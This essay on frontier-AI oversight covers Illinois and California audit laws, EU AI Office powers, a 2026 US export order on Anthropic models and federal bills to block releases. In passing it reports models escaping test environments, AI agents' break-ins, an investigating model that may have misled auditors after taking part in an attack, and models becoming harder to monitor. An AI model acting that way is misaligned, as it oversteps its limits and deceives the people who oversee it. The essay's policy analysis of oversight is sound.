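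Illinois requires a compliance audit, so the auditor does not have to test a model or judge whether the framework is strict enough. The auditor will have little history to examine at first, because the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day.

The best part of the Illinois design is the access it gives the auditor, who can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. An employee who worried that a published summary left out bad results could show the originals to this outside auditor.

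State officials see much less than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency management agency. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The law exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" the state from public-records requests, so legislators may have expected officials to obtain them sometimes. But the developer decides what to redact before the officials who could penalise it read the findings. The EU's rule for platforms is better because it keeps secrets from the public while letting the regulator see them.

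A developer may eventually be able to comply with a federal regime instead of state law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois, unlike California and New York, will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits, which one draft bill in Congress would do.

### California's verifiers and its register

Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, from SB 53. They did so to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The two laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 regulate auditors but don't require any AI company to hire one.

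California's SB 813 creates a state designation, "independent verification organization", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems or models. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for designating these organizations and the procedures for suspending them. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) lets a verifier accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as they don't depend on the result. The verifier must also be free of the company's control.

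An SB 813 verifier can look at the risks of the model itself, which the Illinois auditor doesn't have to do. But verifiers propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply, and a company that expects a bad result can decline to hire a verifier or look for one with easier tests. Verifiers must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, funding and governance, but they don't have to report what they found at any particular company.

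A company might still volunteer for an audit because it could matter in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives careful companies a reason to seek an assessment, but it also gives any company a reason to prefer a lenient assessor. Much therefore depends on how strictly the agency chooses and removes verifiers.

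AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains more detailed rules on independence than the Illinois act. Auditors may not assess their own work. They may not assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months, and the people doing an audit may not negotiate for a job there until it is over. An earlier version would have barred auditors from joining the company for a year afterwards, which would have done more to discourage them from going easy on a future employer.

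The auditor gives its report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it or send it to the state. The auditor must keep its evidence for ten years, and the agency may investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register. Officials could use this power to recheck an audit, but they would need a complaint first, and few people outside the company will have seen the report. Accounting firms that follow their profession's standards are exempt from many of the detailed rules, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

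| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who must receive the full report | Are there routine rechecks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Plant and regulator | Yes, of 20% of readings |
| EU platform audits | Platform | Platform | Platform and regulators | No |
| Illinois act | Developer | Developer | Developer | No |
| California, SB 813 | Company, if it wants an assessment | Company | Not specified | No |
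| California, AB 1405 | Company | Company | Company | No, only investigations after complaints |

Both California laws may soon matter more. Governor Newsom says he has ordered state agencies to fast-track them, and the recommendations published in November would require independent testing. If legislators agree, they will have to decide whether companies may keep choosing their own testers.

### Objections to compulsory audits

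Few people are qualified to audit AI developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts a shortage, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence from the developers. Joint teams could help, as could firms that already audit cybersecurity. Illinois also requires only one audit a year for each large frontier developer, and there are few such developers. The shortage is a better argument against extending audits to every high-risk product than against the Illinois requirement. The EU already has a shortage of notified bodies.

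Cost is a weak objection for the largest companies. The $400,000 of credits in the Hugging Face investigation equals 0.08% of the minimum annual revenue that qualifies a company as a large frontier developer, though it excludes the investigators' time. OpenAI and Anthropic approved of the Illinois bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. A state's costs may be harder to cover. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Industry associations opposed that version, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*.

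A central fund need not cost developers more than hiring their own auditors. Illinois already plans to charge large frontier developers a share of its administrative costs, and legislators could collect audit fees the same way. The state would then pay the auditors, so no developer could threaten to switch to another one.

Audits also create new ways for secrets to leak, because an auditor with access to a developer's security plans or biological test results is an attractive target for spies. Illinois lets developers require auditors to read documents on the premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. These precautions are reasonable for the most dangerous material, but if a developer applies them to everything, the auditor may be unable to show how it reached its conclusions. The developer could keep a sealed copy of whatever the auditor relied on, so that a second auditor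 could check the work on the premises.

Even a thorough auditor may depend on tools it can't fully trust. The Hugging Face investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' messages, although a version of that model had taken part in the attack. According to TNW, they could not rule out that it had misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote METR's report, called the work a "slop-vestigation". Reading a random sample by hand, or using another company's model as well, would give auditors some idea of how often the first model was wrong.

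I think the most serious objection is that people will mistake a clean audit for proof of safety. Customers who read that an independent auditor found "substantial compliance" may not realise that nobody tested the model. Defenders can reply that without an audit the public has only the company's word, and that an auditor can say what it did not examine. AB 1405 requires auditors to say this, including any important gaps in their access. The Illinois act requires auditors to describe their methods and the information they reviewed, but not to disclose what they asked for and didn't get.

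## Government testing and the power to stop a release

Illinois will require auditors from 2028. They can report that a developer broke its own framework, but they cannot keep a dangerous model off the market. Under the strictest form of oversight, a public body runs its own tests on the model or can forbid its release. An agency may have the power to test models but not to block them, or it may be able to block a model based on tests that someone else ran.

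The EU has had the power to test general-purpose models and to stop their release since 2 August 2026. The US federal government relies on voluntary reviews, although in June it used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

### What the AI Office can do

In an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists the main powers, each of which has its own article in the AI Act:

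| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to it if necessary |
| 93 | Order the provider to correct a problem |
| 101 | Impose fines |

The Office can evaluate a model to check whether it complies, if the provider's documents don't settle that, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can then require better safeguards, restrict the model's availability, or have the provider withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

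Stan adds that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But providers don't need its approval to release them, so the Office may not examine a model until people are already using it. This is manageable if the model runs only on the provider's computers, because the provider can switch it off. But if the provider has published the weights, a recall cannot retrieve the copies people have downloaded.

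The Commission has so far mostly asked questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates the AI Office's first formal requests to 24 August. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates them to 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies received requests about safety, security and copyright. On 11 September, a spokesman said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

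According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in November about their agents' break-ins and about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Commission does not appear to have restricted a model or fined a provider yet. Three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders in an open letter to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what companies report about their computing power and test results.

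That would take more staff. The unit that holds the new powers had 36 people when those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about one person for each model that Epoch AI counted above the EU's compute threshold by mid-2025. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and it has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers that could help it decide which models to examine first.

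### Voluntary review and an export order in the United States

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, dated 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary framework in which federal agencies assess frontier models for national security risks. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing before release. A developer that expects a bad result can therefore decline the review.

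Ten days later, the government showed that it could restrict a model without a licensing law. Researchers had found ways around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it not to let foreign nationals anywhere in the world use either model. Anthropic responded by suspending access to both on 12 June, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Mills describes the letter as the first direct use of US export controls on model weights.

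The restrictions did not last long. On 26 June, the government allowed some US companies to use Mythos, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

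The 18-day episode shows how quickly a determined government can act. But export law governs who may receive a technology, not how safe it must be, so other developers could not learn from the order which tests their own models would have to pass. Export law is also poorly suited to a model that escapes its developer's controls before anyone outside the company has access to it.

### Proposals for a power to block

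Several proposals would create a dedicated power to stop a release, but none is law. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

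Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. They had not published its text by mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced another bill on 24 September. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, Mills reports.

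The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of these bills it hasn't passed by then will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November, so the next Congress may start from different drafts.

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June, and Anthropic published its proposed framework on 10 June. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. California's recommendations came out on 18 November.

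| Proposal | Trigger | Tester | Deadline | Power to block | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Model above 10^26 operations; outside assessment only for the largest developers | Licensed private verifier | Report at least every six months | Commerce Secretary, if catastrophic risk is imminent | Overrides state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports |
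| Senate draft | Most advanced models | In dispute | Not public | Federal government, subject to challenge in court | Overrides state AI laws |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Frontier models, with no threshold set | Federal testing centre | Before release, but the developer may ship if the centre is late | None for the tester | Overrides state frontier laws |
| Anthropic's framework and Amodei's essay | Model above 10^25 operations, and high AI revenue or research spending | Independent evaluators; Amodei would place some inside companies | First evaluator within six months; Amodei adds a wait before a much stronger model helps build its successor | Agency or court could block deployment; Amodei would include training | Leaves state law alone unless federal law is at least as strong |
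| California's recommendations | Baseline standards for all AI companies | Independent testers | During training, development and deployment | State could order an emergency shutdown | Would add to state law |

Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which would partly close the timing gap that California's SB 53 leaves for models used inside a company. To address the same danger, California's recommendations would, according to the Governor, let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. They would also require companies to prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models.

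### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The House bill, the most detailed of the federal proposals, has three tiers of developer. The lowest tier covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The middle tier, large frontier developers, also requires revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over the previous 36 months. For the top tier, very large developers, those thresholds rise to $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. An investor-funded start-up with few customers could reach the bill's middle tier but would fall outside the top tier of the state laws.

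Large developers would need an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are good enough, including for models they use only internally. The verifier would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, and officials could demand the unredacted version, so the developer could not decide what the regulator sees.

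The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also defines acceptable risk, which the state laws do not. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh it, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $1 billion and a 1 in 20 chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million, so the model would pass. A very useful model could therefore be acceptable despite a substantial chance of catastrophe, and the people who benefit may not be the people at risk.

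If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the model to the Commerce Secretary. According to Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use:

- A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days.
- A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days, though the Secretary can renew it on a fresh finding.
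- The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.
- Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful breach would be a crime.

These limits clearly improve on the June export letter, since a developer would know what the government had to show and when the order would end. The bill would also stop federal officials from using other laws to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, though they could presumably still impose export controls for a different reason.

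If a verifier found a risk that was unacceptable but not imminent, the developer would have to respond to the verifier's recommendations within 14 days, and the verifier would give an opinion on the response. The bill does not require the developer to adopt the recommendations, although the Commerce Department's rules could. Without such a rule, a developer could publish an unfavorable assessment and still release the model.

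The bill also lets officials raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the bill to smaller training runs if better algorithms made them dangerous.

### When the evaluator runs out of time

OpenAI's blueprint would require testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

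A shortage of testers would quickly matter. Suppose five companies each release six models a year, or 30 in total. If each test occupies one team for six weeks and a team works 48 weeks a year, each team can complete eight tests a year.

| Teams | Tests per year | Released untested, if developers may ship at the deadline | Backlog after a year, if they must wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 22 of 30 | 22 models, or 33 months of work |
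| 2 | 16 | 14 of 30 | 14 models, or 10.5 months of work |
| 3 | 24 | 6 of 30 | 6 models, or 3 months of work |
| 4 | 32 | None, if releases are evenly spaced | None, if releases are evenly spaced |

If each team needs 12 people, three teams would take up all 36 members of the EU's unit, leaving nobody to read documents or investigate incidents. Four teams could handle a year's tests, but might not keep up in a busy month. If all five companies submitted a model in the same week, the fifth test would have to wait six weeks and would finish after twelve. With an eight-week deadline, that model would be released four weeks before its results were ready. Competing companies often release models close together, and a company that wanted to avoid a test could submit its model when the evaluator was busy.

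Making developers wait for the test result would close this loophole, but a short-staffed agency would then hold back safe models too. Developers who had to wait would have a good reason to lobby for more testers, which they lack when slow testing benefits them, but they might equally lobby for easier tests.

Congress could instead reduce the number of tests. If only ten of the 30 models were much more capable than their predecessors or had weaker safeguards, two teams could test all ten with time to spare. Someone would have to pick those ten without relying entirely on the developers' own results, perhaps by running a short test on every model first. Congress could also let the agency extend its deadline when a short test gave a worrying result.

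Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could act if an evaluator did not have enough time or access for a sound evaluation, so a developer that stalled could face fines or a ban on further releases. However, one of the framework's optional safeguards would undermine government testing. It would allow the agency to act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant danger, and not on its own assessment of risk. If the agency's staff found a danger that the evaluator had missed, they might have no power to act on it.

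More staff would not settle how to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. Khan points out that nobody has an agreed method, and that OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop the methods with the companies it tests. California could not enforce its proposed cap on self-improvement without a way to measure it. Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier companies, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry. They would still need computing power, security clearances, access to the models, and salaries high enough to compete with the companies.

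### One federal law or several state laws

The White House wants a single national standard. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump argued that differing state rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. This argument is weaker for frontier safety, because California, New York and Illinois copied much of their laws from one another, and those laws exempt start-ups from the heaviest duties.

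The argument for federal rather than state authority is stronger for the power to block a model. If California ordered a company to shut down a model, people in every other state could lose access to it, even if their own governments considered it safe. A federal agency would also have access to classified intelligence on weapons and foreign hackers, which a state office usually lacks.

Congress has considered several ways of overriding state law. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden, for three years, state laws on developing AI models but not laws on using AI. The FRONTIER Act's override is narrower, aimed at the three state frontier laws, and leaves states free to regulate deployers and protect children. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal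 reports and sue developers that break the federal law. The bill would probably prevent California from requiring independent testing of frontier models for catastrophic risk, but its effect on an emergency shutdown power is less clear.

The timing of the override may matter as much as its scope. Developers would have at least a year after the FRONTIER Act became law to publish their frameworks. Verifiers would start later, because the Commerce Department would first have to write licensing rules and find a qualified applicant. If the override took effect immediately, California could lose its working law a year before the federal one required the same documents. Khan warns that OpenAI's blueprint, which also has an override, could create the same gap. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins.

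Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets a stricter condition and opposes any override unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own framework. The FRONTIER Act does not meet that condition, because its computing-power threshold is ten times as high and it lets the government block a model only when the danger is imminent.

### Who gains from a power to block

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests, often by making compliance too expensive for rivals. A company with thousands of employees can cope with a six-week test more easily than one about to release its first large model. Khan compares the audits and tests in OpenAI's blueprint to a "tollbooth" that a start-up would reach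 just as it entered the frontier tier.

How serious this objection is depends on the threshold and on who pays. It is weak against the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, because a firm that has spent $10 billion in three years is not a struggling newcomer. It is stronger against California's recommendation of baseline standards for all AI companies, unless legislators keep the duties light for small ones. Capture could also happen after a law passes, if the agency relies on the largest companies to design its tests.

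Officials could also use the power to punish a company they dislike. The FRONTIER Act gives the final decision to the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee, who would not need the agreement of the department's AI security chief. Court review would help, but a developer could lose customers before a judge ruled. Anthropic therefore suggests making the agency go to court first, except in emergencies, and holding equally capable models to the same standards. The company published these proposals two days before it suspended the two models over the Commerce Department's letter.

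Governor Newsom and Amodei both argue that standards companies set for themselves are no longer enough to address the risks. Newsom points to the dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments. Anthropic supported the state transparency laws but now says that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". Rules that let a government block a release would bind Anthropic's competitors, but they would also apply to Anthropic's own models.

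The case for letting a government stop a release is strongest when the release can't be undone, such as when a developer publishes the weights of a model that can help people make biological weapons. By comparison, an unjustified order delaying a release by 45 days would cost the developer six weeks of sales and give its rivals time to catch up.
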